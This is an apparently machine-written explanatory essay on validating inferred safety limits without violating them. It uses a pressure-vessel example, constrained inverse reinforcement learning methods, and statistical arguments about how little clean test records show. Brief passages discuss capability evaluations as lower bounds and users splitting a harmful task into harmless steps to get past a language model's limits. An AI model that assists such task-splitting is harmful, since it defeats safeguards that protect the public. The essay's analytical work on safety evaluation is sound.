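# Validating an inferred safety boundary without crossing it in the real world

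## What it means for a safety boundary to be in the right place

A safety boundary separates what a system may do from what would cause serious harm. A crane has a load it must not lift, a robot arm has a region it must not enter, and a language model has requests it must not fulfil. Often nobody knows where the boundary is, so engineers estimate it from past records, tests, or the behaviour of experts who stayed on the safe side. The most direct way to check the estimate is to go past it and see what happens. Rope makers routinely do this by loading a sample until it snaps and recording the load at which it broke.

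Some safety limits can't be checked by crossing them, because a single real violation would be the catastrophe they exist to prevent. For example, testers can't let a novice build a biological weapon to find out whether a language model would help. They have to judge whether the limit is in the right place using evidence from the safe side of it or substitutes for a real violation.

### One log, two worlds

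Suppose the operators of a pressure vessel have logged 3,000 batches. None went above 7.0 bar, and the vessel held every time. A learning program infers from the log that the limit is 7.5 bar. The log is consistent with two possible worlds. In world A, the vessel is sound and bursts at 8.0 bar. In world B, one weld has an unnoticed crack, and the vessel bursts at 7.3 bar.

The *true boundary* is the line beyond which an action or state is catastrophic. It is at 8.0 bar in world A and 7.3 bar in world B. The *inferred boundary* is the estimate of that line, which is 7.5 bar in both worlds because the program learned from the same log in each. A *safe set* is all the states or actions on the permitted side of a boundary. The estimated safe set ends at 7.5 bar, which is below the true limit in world A and above it in world B.

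Each entry in the log consists of a pressure no higher than 7.0 bar and the fact that the vessel held. World A implies that outcome for every pressure below 8.0, and world B implies it for every pressure below 7.3, so both imply the entire log with certainty. Under Bayes' rule, evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities that they give to it:

P(log | A) / P(log | B) = 1³⁰⁰⁰ = 1

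An operator who gave world B one chance in fifty before the first batch should still give it the same chance after the last, and another million batches at the same pressures would not change that. The log does rule out a vessel that bursts at 6.5 bar, so it gives a lower bound on the true boundary but no upper bound.

*Coverage* means whether data include the kinds of cases a conclusion is about. Three thousand batches are a lot of data, but they provide no coverage between 7.0 and 7.5 bar.

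The operators might distrust the estimate and cap the vessel at 7.2 bar, which would leave a *margin* of 0.3 bar. A margin is the distance that someone deliberately keeps between permitted behaviour and the estimated boundary. This one would save them in both worlds, but they could not have known from the log that 0.3 bar was enough, and with a slightly worse crack it would not have been. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025), which presents a method for learning where a robot may go, the margin and the required probability of safety are both "design parameters", so someone has to choose them.

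Any limit above 7.0 bar therefore rests on an assumption. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, showed precisely what kind. They considered a machine, such as a rover on unknown terrain, for which every state *s* has a safety value *r(s)* that must stay above a threshold *h*. The operators know *h* but not *r*. The rover starts among states that they know to be safe, takes noisy measurements as it goes, and may never enter an unsafe state. Turchetta and colleagues called the task impossible without some prior knowledge about *r*, because *r* might drop abruptly between one state and the next. So they assumed that it cannot change faster than some rate *L*. A new state *s* then counts as safe if some state *s′* in the known safe set satisfies

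r(s′) − ε − L · d(s, s′) > h

where ε is the uncertainty about *r* and *d* is the distance between the two states. To put invented figures on it: if the value at the rover's position is 5 above the threshold, uncertain by 1, and can fall by at most 2 per metre, then all the ground less than 2 metres away is safe. The rover can go there, measure again and repeat the step, provided that it can also get back. The region eventually stops growing, and what it has reached by then is the largest set that any algorithm could class as safe from that start without entering an unsafe state.

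Everything here depends on *L*. In World B, a reasonable-looking *L* is wrong: a cracked weld holds repeatedly and then fails.

Some methods estimate two safe sets instead of a single boundary. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) forms them from upper and lower confidence bounds on the unknown safety value. The pessimistic set contains states that are safe with high probability, and the optimistic set contains states that could still turn out to be safe. For the vessel, the log alone supports a pessimistic set that ends at 7.0 bar and an optimistic set with no upper limit.

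### Two ways to be wrong

*Unsafe acceptance* means permitting something beyond the true boundary, and *needless exclusion* means forbidding something safe. With a limit of 7.5 bar, operators in world A needlessly give up the range from 7.5 to 8.0 bar, while operators in world B are allowed to run at 7.4 bar, which blows up the vessel.

*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) tests how well programs can recover a hidden limit on a simulated robot's position, which must not go below −3 along one axis. The paper's own method, working from a single run that respected the limit, put it at −2.05. A rival method, which also had less careful runs to learn from, put it at −3.99. The errors are almost the same size, but the first rules out about one unit of safe positions, while the second allows about one unit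 of unsafe ones. Zhang and colleagues could tell which was which because they knew the true limit in the simulation, which they would not know for a real plant.

The two errors rarely have similar costs. Suppose that raising the vessel's limit from 7.0 to 7.5 bar would earn a profit *G* over its working life in world A but cause a burst costing *C* in world B, and that the operators give world B a probability *p*. On average, raising the limit pays only if *pC* is less than (1 − *p*)*G*. If a burst costs a thousand times the profit, *p* has to be below about one in a thousand, and the log cannot lower *p*, as shown above. Operators can also relax a limit later if it is too strict, but if it is too loose, they find out when the vessel bursts and it is too late to correct the limit.

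In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to the statistics of experiments on how much AI models help people do harm. They argue that overlooking a model that pushes a malicious actor past a catastrophic threshold is worse than a false alarm, so such experiments should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter. This standard is demanding for research with human subjects, but it still allows up to a one-in-twenty chance of missing an effect of that size, which is a high risk if the effect is a catastrophe.

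Needless exclusion still does harm. The surest way to avoid unsafe acceptance is to forbid everything that nobody has yet tried. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the trivial solution to learning limits from demonstrations. A violation count cannot reveal the problem with it. In one of the mazes that Zhang and colleagues used, a program that imitates demonstrations without learning any explicit boundary spent only 0.1% of its time steps in forbidden areas, but it reached the goal from 5 of 20 starting points, while a planner with the true map reached it from 19. Caution can also exclude safe ground permanently. *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (2024) gives an example with two separate safe regions, in which conventional safe-learning methods start in one and never explore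 the other.

Reward pushes in the opposite direction. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) contrasts very conservative programs, which avoid whatever the experts did not demonstrate, with programs that become more likely to pass through states of uncertain safety when the expected payoff is high. The vessel's operators would have a similar incentive, since higher pressure means more product.

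A fixed limit can even produce both errors at different times. Liu and colleagues gave the example of a minimum distance between cars that a program infers from recorded driving. The same distance may be overly cautious or dangerously lax, depending on speed, traffic and weather. Nobody can say whether it is right without specifying those conditions.

### Verification and validation

*Verification* shows that a system meets a stated specification, while *validation* shows that the specification matches what is really safe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from companies, governments and universities, expresses the difference as two questions: "did I build the system right?" and "did I build the right system?"

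Suppose engineers fit the vessel with a controller and prove that it will never let the pressure exceed 7.5 bar. Even if the proof is correct and the controller works as specified, the vessel in world B bursts at 7.3 bar. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets out a programme for building AI systems with mathematical guarantees. By its definitions, a guarantee comes from a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier, and it holds only with respect to that model and specification.

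Verification and validation are easy to confuse when limits are learned, because the specification often comes from the same data as the system. *ActSafeGuard* (2026) reports an experiment on programs that control robots. The researchers set the position and speed limits at the minimum and maximum values in the training data, so every training example lay within them. Programs that learned from those examples still broke the limits. With limits on position only, the average step safety rate over four handling tasks was about 51% for one underlying model and 23% for another. That is a serious failure of verification, but even a score of 100% would not have been evidence that the limits were valid. The extremes of a data set mark where the demonstrators happened to stop, and the point at which a robot starts to break things may be somewhere else.

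The word "validation" adds to the difficulty because it has two meanings. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021) explains that in the functional safety standard for cars, validation means checking whether the requirements are sufficient and adequate to guarantee safety. Machine-learning researchers usually mean only a performance test on a selected data set. A developer can therefore truthfully report that a model passed validation when nobody has checked whether its limits are right. Carmakers usually check whether the requirements are sufficient through extensive testing in real operating conditions, but testers cannot go as far as the boundary when a single violation would be catastrophic.

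### Limits on conduct and thresholds of capability

In AI safety, the word "boundary" covers two different things. One is a limit a system has learned to place on its conduct, such as the region a robot avoids, the requests a language model refuses, or the computers and accounts an AI agent is authorized to access. Testers can watch the conduct, at least in the situations they think to set up, and ask whether the system keeps to the limit and whether the limit is right.

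The second of those is harder here than it is for steel. A steel vessel bursts at a definite pressure, whether or not anyone knows what it is. The *Singapore Consensus* describes the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour as difficult to define precisely, even though developers now publish long specifications of how their models should act. Some biology lab protocols are used in both harmless and harmful experiments. A user can also split a harmful task into steps that are each harmless, so a model might judge every request correctly and still help with the harmful task.

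The other kind of boundary is a *capability threshold*, the level of dangerous ability at which a developer says a model needs stronger safeguards. A model can be above it without having done anything wrong. Evaluators must judge whether the model *could* do serious harm, without letting it do so, and Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing it on harmless stand-in tasks. Unsafe acceptance here means treating a model as below the threshold when it is above.

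AI developers' safety policies also use margins, though seldom numerical ones. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since replaced, allowed a model to keep its existing safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The thresholds themselves are written definitions that people revise, and evaluators can hardly tell which side of a threshold a model is on if its definition is ambiguous. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) issued a clearer definition of its threshold for AI research and development after readers pointed out that the wording could be clearer.

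A capability test shows the least that the model can do, so taking the result as the model's limit errs towards unsafe acceptance. The vessel's log also gives a lower bound, but on what the vessel can withstand, so operators who stay within it err towards caution. The *Singapore Consensus* states that the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst possible, and that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. Companies and governments still rely partly on such evaluations when deciding on releases, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), even though test conditions differ from real use to varying degrees.

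### What to ask of the evidence

It helps to ask the same three questions about any evidence for either kind of boundary. What did anyone observe? What assumption extends that observation to the side nobody observed? What would reveal that assumption to be false if it were?

The *Singapore Consensus* calls for evaluation reports to document the second answer, the assumptions that connect observed behaviour to risk. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) turns the third into a procedure for claims about what an AI system can do. An evaluator specifies the claim, identifies the theoretical assumptions behind it, works out what a system would need to satisfy them, and then checks whether the proposed test can distinguish the real capability from behaviour that merely resembles it. The test fails this check if a system without the underlying mechanism can pass it.

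The log of 3,000 batches at or below 7.0 bar would be the same for the cracked vessel of world B as for the sound one. Inferring that the vessel is safe up to 7.5 bar therefore requires assuming that it has no hidden flaw that would make it fail sooner. An X-ray of the welds might reveal such a flaw without anyone raising the pressure, but another 3,000 batches at those pressures would not.

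## What safe demonstrations reveal about a hidden limit

The earlier calculation for worlds A and B used only the logged outcomes, in which the vessel held every time. But the log also records which pressures the operators chose. If a higher pressure would have earned more, they presumably had a reason to stop at 7.0 bar. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* is a family of machine-learning methods that try to infer such reasons, in the form of a limit, from the behaviour of careful experts.

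People often respect limits that nobody has written down. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues) gives the example of a friend who makes toast in your kitchen and doesn't need to be told not to break the plates. A household robot would have to learn that rule, and one way it could do so is by watching people.

However, the actions experts avoid are evidence about the limit they respect, which matches the true boundary only if they know where that boundary is. Nobody has noticed the crack in world B, so the operators would make the same choices in both worlds, and taking those choices into account doesn't change the odds between A and B.

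### How a program infers a limit

Reinforcement learning trains a program to pick actions that bring as much reward as possible. A *constrained Markov decision process* adds a second quantity, a cost, and a budget for it. The program looks for the behaviour that solves

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ε

where *r* is the reward and *c* the cost of taking action *aₜ* in state *sₜ*, γ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less, and ε is the budget. For the vessel, the reward would be yield, and the cost would be 1 for any moment beyond the limit and 0 otherwise. With a budget of zero the limit is hard, and no run may cross it. With a larger budget it is soft. Liu and colleagues note that a soft limit permits visits to very costly states, as long as they are rare enough to keep the average within budget. That may be fine for wear on a motor, but not for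 a burst vessel.

In the inverse problem, the learner is given the reward and recordings of an expert who kept within the budget, but not the cost. It infers the cost in rounds, which Liu and colleagues illustrate with an expert who takes a roundabout route across a grid. The learner first plans the best route without any limits, which is the direct one. The expert did not go that way, so the learner marks a region on the direct route as forbidden and plans again. If the new route still differs from the expert's, the learner forbids part of that route too, and repeats this until its best route matches the expert's.

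Most methods decide what to forbid by maximum likelihood, following Scobee and Sastry (2020). They assume that an expert never takes a forbidden path and takes a permitted path τ with a probability proportional to exp(r(τ)), so that better-paying paths are more likely. The probability of a demonstrated path is then

exp(r(τ)) / Z

where *Z* is the sum of exp(r) over all permitted paths. Forbidding a path that the expert never took makes *Z* smaller and the demonstrations more probable, and the effect is largest for paths that would have paid well. So behaviour that would have been lucrative but never appears is probably forbidden.

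Suppose the vessel has settings at every half bar from 6.0 to 8.0, and each step up adds one unit of reward. With no limit, operators who follow the formula would choose 7.0 bar or less in only 13% of batches. With a limit of 7.0 bar, they would do so every time. Each batch run at 7.0 bar or less therefore favours the limit by nearly eight to one, and ten such batches favour it by more than 700 million to one. The lowest setting the operators turned down is 7.5 bar, so the limit they respect is between 7.0 and 7.5. A program that looks for the least restrictive limit would report 7.5, as in the original example.

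If yield peaks at 7.0 bar instead, operators who always choose the best setting will stop there with or without a limit, so their log is no evidence of one. Under the exponential formula, the log does count as evidence, but only because the formula assumes that people sometimes pick a slightly worse setting. If reward falls by one unit for each step above 7.0, the formula predicts that operators without a limit would stray to 7.5 or 8.0 in a quarter of batches, so ten batches without straying favour a limit by 18 to 1. But the operators may have just been following a recipe card that specified 7.0, in which case they would have stayed there even without a limit.

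Kim and colleagues identify this as a general weakness. A formula that gives every reachable state some probability pushes the learner towards the trivial solution of forbidding whatever the expert did not do. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* describes a related problem with some methods that score each step by how much it resembles the demonstrations, treat the score as a probability of being safe, and multiply the scores along a path. A path of 100 steps that each score 0.99 scores 0.37 overall, so a long path can look dangerous even when every step looks fine.

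### Why one record fits many limits

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out which costs are consistent with an expert who makes the best permitted choice:

- An action that the expert takes carries no extra cost.
- An action that the expert avoids, although it would pay more, must carry extra cost. Otherwise the expert would have done better to take it.
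- An action that the expert avoids and that would pay no more carries no extra cost.

The last case is the vessel whose yield peaks at 7.0 bar. The learned cost doesn't penalise 7.5 bar. If the plant later switches to a product whose yield keeps rising past 7.0 bar, a controller that relies on this cost will exceed that pressure.

All of this requires knowing the reward. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) studies the reverse problem, in which the learner knows the limit and has to infer the reward. In its smallest example, an expert chooses between actions worth 0 and 2 and may take the better one at most 75% of the time. Without the limit, an expert who follows the exponential formula would take it 88% of the time. With the limit, the expert takes it exactly 75% of the time, and would still do so if the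 better action were worth 3 or 300. Once a limit binds, behaviour no longer shows how much the expert wanted to go further.

The same example shows why it is hard to infer a limit without knowing the reward. An observer who had never heard of the 75% rule could explain the expert's behaviour with no limit and a reward of 1.1. Similarly, the vessel's operators might want more pressure but be holding back, or they might be content with 7.0. Liu and colleagues explain that most methods avoid this ambiguity by assuming the learner can observe the reward. Operators of a chemical plant may well know its yield curve, but it is much harder to write down everything a driver wants from a journey.

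Even when the reward is known, two limits that differ only in places the expert never visits fit the demonstrations equally well. Kim and colleagues therefore use several tasks that share the same limits but have different rewards, so that the experts visit more places. They tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, where walking through a wall is possible but penalized. From a single task, their program found every wall but also marked 15 of the 64 open squares as wall, which would have made more than half of the ten tasks impossible. Learning ten separate limits and averaging them did not help, but a single limit fitted to all ten tasks at once came close to the true map.

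Identifying a limit everywhere takes far more than ten tasks. Kim and colleagues prove that a learner can do it if it sees as many distinct optimal experts as there are combinations of state and action, and if each expert goes right up to the limit. For a grid of 36 squares with four moves from each, that is 144 experts. The useful logs for the vessel therefore come from products that improve with pressure, and even a thousand batches of a product that is best made at 6.0 bar would add nothing.

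Kim and colleagues consider full identification too strong a goal and offer a statistical guarantee instead. If tasks come at random from a fixed distribution and the learner has seen enough of them, it will on average violate the true limit only slightly more than the experts do on new tasks. This is a sensible target for a robot that might chip a plate, but an average is much less reassuring when failure on a single task would be catastrophic.

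### Limits that depend on the machine

Experts avoid both failure and the states in which nothing has gone wrong yet but failure has become unavoidable. Control engineers call the set of states from which failure is unavoidable a *backward reachable tube*. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* argues that methods that infer limits from demonstrations learn this larger set. The size of this set depends on how the system moves, so the learned limit partly reflects the machine the experts used.

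For example, the vessel in world A bursts at 8.0 bar. If the pressure rises by another 0.4 bar after an operator cuts the heat, an expert who knows both figures never heats past 7.6 bar, and a learner would put the limit there. The cooling can later change while the vessel's burst pressure stays the same. If engineers install faster cooling that reduces the overshoot to 0.1 bar, the learned limit is needlessly strict. If the cooling system clogs and the overshoot grows to 0.8 bar, a burst becomes unavoidable at 7.2 bar, but the learned limit still permits heating to 7.5 bar.

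A change in reward can also undo a learned limit if the program stores the limit as a penalty subtracted from the reward rather than as a prohibition. Yue and colleagues compare the two with an example in which a route through an unsafe state has a reward of 2, a safe route has a reward of 1, and the expert takes the safe one. A penalty of 1.5 explains this choice because it lowers the unsafe route's value to 0.5. In a slightly different environment, the unsafe route has a reward of 2.5 and the safe one 0.5. The same penalty lowers the unsafe route's value only to 1, so the program takes it, whereas a prohibition would still block it.

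The same thing happened in their experiments on four small grids, where they raised the reward at the goal and made movement less predictable after training. Programs with learned penalties became unsafe, while programs with learned prohibitions reached zero violations and matched the expert's reward. However, prohibitions need more data to learn, and they are guaranteed to transfer only for actions that are tempting and forbidden in both the old and new environments. The guarantee doesn't cover a hazard that tempted nobody in the old environment.

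### Accepting only what the experts did

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, take a much more cautious approach. Their method, Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), does not try to work out why experts stopped, so it needs no knowledge of their rewards. It describes each demonstrated way of behaving by its expected totals on a list of features, such as speed or time spent off the road. If two ways of behaving are within budget, then so is any blend of them, because the cost of the blend is a weighted average:

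cost(blend) = λ · cost(first) + (1 − λ) · cost(second) ≤ budget

where λ is between 0 and 1. CoCoRL accepts every behaviour whose totals are a blend of demonstrated totals, and nothing else. Lindner and colleagues prove that everything in this set is safe. They also prove that no larger set could carry the same guarantee, because for any behaviour outside it there is some possible limit that fits all the demonstrations and forbids that behaviour.

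With the right features, CoCoRL would cap the vessel at 7.0 bar. This limit protects the vessel in world B but rules out 1 bar of safe pressure in world A.

The guarantee holds even if the experts are unskilled, provided that their demonstrations were safe, that they all faced the same limits, and that the cost is a weighted sum of the chosen features. In practice, I would worry most about the last assumption, though the vessel already makes the danger clear.

 

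Suppose average pressure is the only feature. A batch that spends half its time at 5.0 bar and half at 8.5 bar averages 6.75 bar, which is within the demonstrated range, but it bursts the vessel in both worlds. Bursting depends on whether the pressure exceeds a threshold, and no multiple of the average captures that. Features that record time in each pressure band would solve the problem, because the operators spent no time above 7.0 bar, so no blend of their batches includes any.

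The guarantee also concerns expected cost, so if the budget is above zero, a behaviour can stay within the budget on average and still cross the limit in some runs. The guarantee weakens further when the program has to estimate the totals from a finite number of recordings. In that case, the expected cost stays within a small tolerance of the budget with high probability.

Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL in a driving simulator, where it learned from cars turning left or right at a junction and then had to drive a car straight on. It did so safely, and it also stayed safe when the researchers replaced defensive drivers in the surrounding traffic with aggressive ones. It needed about 200 demonstrations to drive well, and when it could not find an acceptable plan, the car stopped before the junction and stayed there. Kim and colleagues object that a learner confined to blends of past behaviour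 cannot meaningfully generalise and might do very badly on a new task. The junction results show that CoCoRL can manage a new task close to the old ones, but that it can fail to complete the task when no good blend is available.

### Learning from better-paying alternatives

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues published Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), a method that goes beyond what the experts did, still without any unsafe data. It is named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which describe the best choice under a limit. Roughly, at that choice, either no small change would increase the reward, or every small change that would increase it would cross the limit. If yield is still rising where expert operators stop, the limit must be there.

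CF-KKT first learns from the recordings how the system responds to actions. It then fits a neural network to the limit using the KKT conditions, which the experts' own steps should satisfy, and a set of imagined alternatives. To create an alternative, the program takes a short stretch of a demonstration, changes the actions at random, and predicts the result with its learned model, so nobody has to carry out the new actions. If the altered stretch would have earned more reward than the original, counting the estimated value of where it ends up, the program treats it as a probable violation.

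Zhang and colleagues prove that this labelling is correct if the expert's behaviour is the best possible within the limit and the predictions are exact. They don't expect either condition to hold exactly. If the expert overlooks a safe improvement, the program will forbid it. Where yield peaks at 7.0 bar, no imagined batch at a higher pressure yields more, so the program has nothing to label.

Users can partly check the assumption about experts by measuring how well the demonstrations satisfy the KKT conditions, which doesn't require knowing the true limit. In tests where the program was given the form of the limit, it estimated −2.98 for a true value of −3.0 on one simulated robot. The much larger error described earlier, −2.05 for the same true value, came from a robot whose demonstrations fitted the conditions less well. A poor fit is therefore a useful warning, but a good fit is less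 informative because operators who optimise perfectly against a mistaken limit would also produce one.

On five simulated robot tasks, CF-KKT reduced violations by between 34.6% and 96.8% compared with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learned from 200,000 steps recorded from programs that may have broken the limit. In the best case, CF-KKT averaged 2.8 violating steps per thousand, compared with 87.5 for ICSDICE. This shows that a learner can do without unsafe recordings, but 2.8 violations per thousand steps is still far too many for a limit that nobody may cross even once.

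### Benchmarks with a hidden answer

Zhang and colleagues could calculate those percentages because each simulated task has a true limit, which they hid from the learner and used only for scoring. Real users don't know the true limit, so they can't score their results this way.

The hidden answer also affects the demonstrations. Kim and colleagues trained their expert programs with the true limit, and Lindner and colleagues generated demonstrations under the true constraints, so these experts are never wrong about where the danger is. Such a benchmark cannot include World B, in which capable operators don't know about the crack, so a good score is no evidence of how a method would perform there.

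Scoring can involve choices that a real user could not easily make. To compare maps of forbidden areas in four mazes, Zhang and colleagues marked the 15% of positions with the highest learned cost as unsafe for every method. CF-KKT's maps overlapped with the true ones much better than the other methods' maps did, averaging 0.71 out of 1, against 0.43 for ICSDICE. This is good evidence that CF-KKT ranks positions sensibly. But someone running a real plant doesn't know what share of the possible states is dangerous, and the share they choose determines where the boundary goes.

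Users who don't know the true limit can still hold back some demonstrations and check whether the learned limit forbids any of them. If it forbids a safe one, it is too strict. But even a limit that is far too loose would pass this check, because all the held-back demonstrations are on the safe side.

Violation counts also fail to distinguish between a misplaced limit and a failure to stay within a correct one. In the same mazes, a planner with the true map still spent up to 6% of its time steps in forbidden areas, because the controller that followed its routes cut corners.

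The robot-control programs tested in *ActSafeGuard* (September 2026) left the range of their training data far more often on some tasks than on others. One program stayed within the position limits in 84% of steps when lifting a pot, while another did so in only 6% when placing a shoe. The second program still placed the shoe in 93% of trials, so success at a task is a poor sign that a program has stayed within the demonstrated range. *ActSafeGuard* attributes the breaches to errors in fitting and sampling and to shifts away from the training data. It adds a layer that shortens any movement that would cross a limit, which raised compliance to 100%.

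Besides the demonstrations, the researchers' only evidence about whether the limits were right was the robot manufacturer's documentation. They compared it with the range in the data and tightened any limit that went beyond the recommended joint range. The equivalent for the vessel would be a design rating or a weld inspection, either of which could expose a mistake that all the operators share.

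So far, researchers have tested these methods mainly on simulated robots and vehicles, and Yue and colleagues mention large language models only as a direction for future work. If a developer tried to infer what a model should never reveal from what careful biologists leave out of their answers, the omissions would be ambiguous. A biologist may leave out a detail because it is dangerous or because it would not have helped the person asking, and a yield that peaks at 7.0 bar is ambiguous in the same way. The danger also depends on what readers can do with the answer, so a limit learned from today's experts could become too loose as people get better tools. Careful answers also provide no evidence about a capability threshold, because they show how someone chose to behave, not what a model could do.

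## What a record without violations proves

The operators may not know where the boundary is, but they can still ask how risky it is to carry on as before. Suppose each ordinary batch has the same small, unknown chance *p* of ending in a burst, perhaps because a valve might stick or a contaminant might set off a runaway reaction. If the batches are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them without a burst is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A large *p* would make a clean record very unlikely. By convention, statisticians reject any value of *p* that would give such a record less than a 5% chance, so the highest value they keep is the solution of

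(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

For 3,000 batches, the limit is 0.1%. That is weak reassurance, because a vessel with that failure rate would have a 95% chance of bursting at least once in the next 3,000 batches. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million batches without a burst, or more than 800 years at ten batches a day.

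The 95% confidence level means that if *p* were above the limit, a record this clean would turn up at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that *p* is below the limit, because calculating that requires some view of *p* from before the test.

### Why testing alone can't show that failures are very rare

Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculated how long testers would have to wait for an aircraft computer to fail. A typical requirement was a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A computer that just met it would run for an average of ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before it failed. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

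Engineers usually fix bugs as they find them, so Butler and Finelli also asked whether they could extrapolate from the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft standard after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

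Testing is more practical for a system that rarely has to act and that testers can run quickly. If it receives one input a day in service and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 months. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs every second, so its testers can't save time this way.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They considered an observer who starts with no useful beliefs about a system and then sees it run for a time *t₀* without failing. Under their model of ignorance, the observer should give it a probability of

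t₀ / (t₀ + t)

of surviving for a further time *t*. When *t* equals *t₀*, this is one half. After 3,000 clean batches, then, the vessel has even odds of getting through 3,000 more, and even odds of surviving a billion hours would require a billion hours of testing.

The best-known version of the argument is about self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) calculated that such cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a fatality to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers, whose rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If the cars did kill people at the human rate, measuring that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

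By September 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had covered 271 million miles without a driver, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026). That is almost the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure assumes no deaths and a constant failure rate.

Crash rates are much easier to measure than death rates because crashes happen more often. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, based on only about 50 million miles. Road testing can therefore show whether robotaxis crash less often than human drivers long before it can show whether they have a lower death rate.

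### Shortening the test with prior evidence

Engineers usually start with evidence from design reviews, inspections and experience with similar systems, and Bayesian methods let them include it in their analysis. But they may express this evidence as a mathematically convenient distribution that assumes more than they know. When the data contain few or no failures, those extra assumptions can determine the result.

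*Conservative Bayesian inference* avoids this by requiring only beliefs that assessors can defend. It then uses the distribution that fits those beliefs but gives the least confidence in the system. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to driving. It supposed that an assessor was 90% sure, before any road tests, that a car was at least 100 times safer than a human driver. In the worst case consistent with this belief, the car is either exactly 100 times safer or very slightly worse than a human. Miles without a violation then distinguish between the two possibilities as slowly as the assessor's belief allows.

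With *θ* for the prior confidence, *ε* for the target failure rate and *b* for the human rate, the odds in the car's favour after *n* miles without a death are

[θ / (1 − θ)] · [(1 − ε) / (1 − b)]ⁿ

The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, so the test has to improve the odds by a factor of 2.1. That takes 69 million miles, a quarter of the distance in *Driving to Safety*. An assessor who starts 10% sure needs the odds to improve by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles.

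The vessel's operators could similarly reduce the number of clean batches they need. If they were 90% sure that the failure rate was at most one in 100 million, they could be 95% sure that it was below one in a million after about 755,000 clean batches instead of three million. But most of their confidence would come from whatever justified the 90%.

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that figure on simulations, on checks of simple backup systems, and on how many of the similar systems that passed similar checks proved safe after long use. Littlewood and Strigini had already examined the historical argument. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the observer began with no view of it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight successes would give a 90% chance. However, a success means that an earlier product achieved the required reliability,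 which takes a great deal of operation to confirm. The new product also has to resemble the old ones, and there was no convincing measure of similarity for software.

In one worked example, a system runs for 1,000 hours without failing, and an observer wants even odds that it will last a million hours. The observer must have given it a 46% chance of lasting that long before the test began, so the test adds very little.

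Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini looked back at this paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and still found its basic message valid. They complained that nobody was collecting the statistics that would support better priors, such as how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. The Bayesian reply is mathematically sound, but I think its main weakness is that the evidence it needs is often missing for new technology.

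### Trials that depend on each other and conditions that change

The calculations so far mostly assume that trials are independent and that the failure rate stays constant. Suppose the 3,000 batches came from 100 deliveries of raw material, with 30 batches from each, and that only a contaminated delivery could cause a burst. If contamination affects all 30 batches in a delivery, the operators have only 100 independent trials, and the record is consistent with up to 3% of deliveries being dangerous.

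*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives several reasons why software failures cluster. Inputs often change gradually, so a system that reaches a difficult set of conditions may stay there for a while. An initial error can also corrupt the program's internal state and make further errors more likely. A long run without failures may therefore mean only that the system has not yet met the conditions in which it fails.

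Salako and Zhao show that if assessors begin with too little confidence in a program, further clean tests will eventually lower that confidence. An unreliable program whose successes and failures come in very long streaks can easily produce a long clean record, so these assessors come to see streaks as a better explanation of the record than reliability.

Conditions also change. If the crack in world B grows a little with every batch, the next 3,000 batches are riskier than the record of the first 3,000 suggests. Butler and Finelli point out that a changing failure rate requires even more testing, because testers have to estimate it separately for each stage of use.

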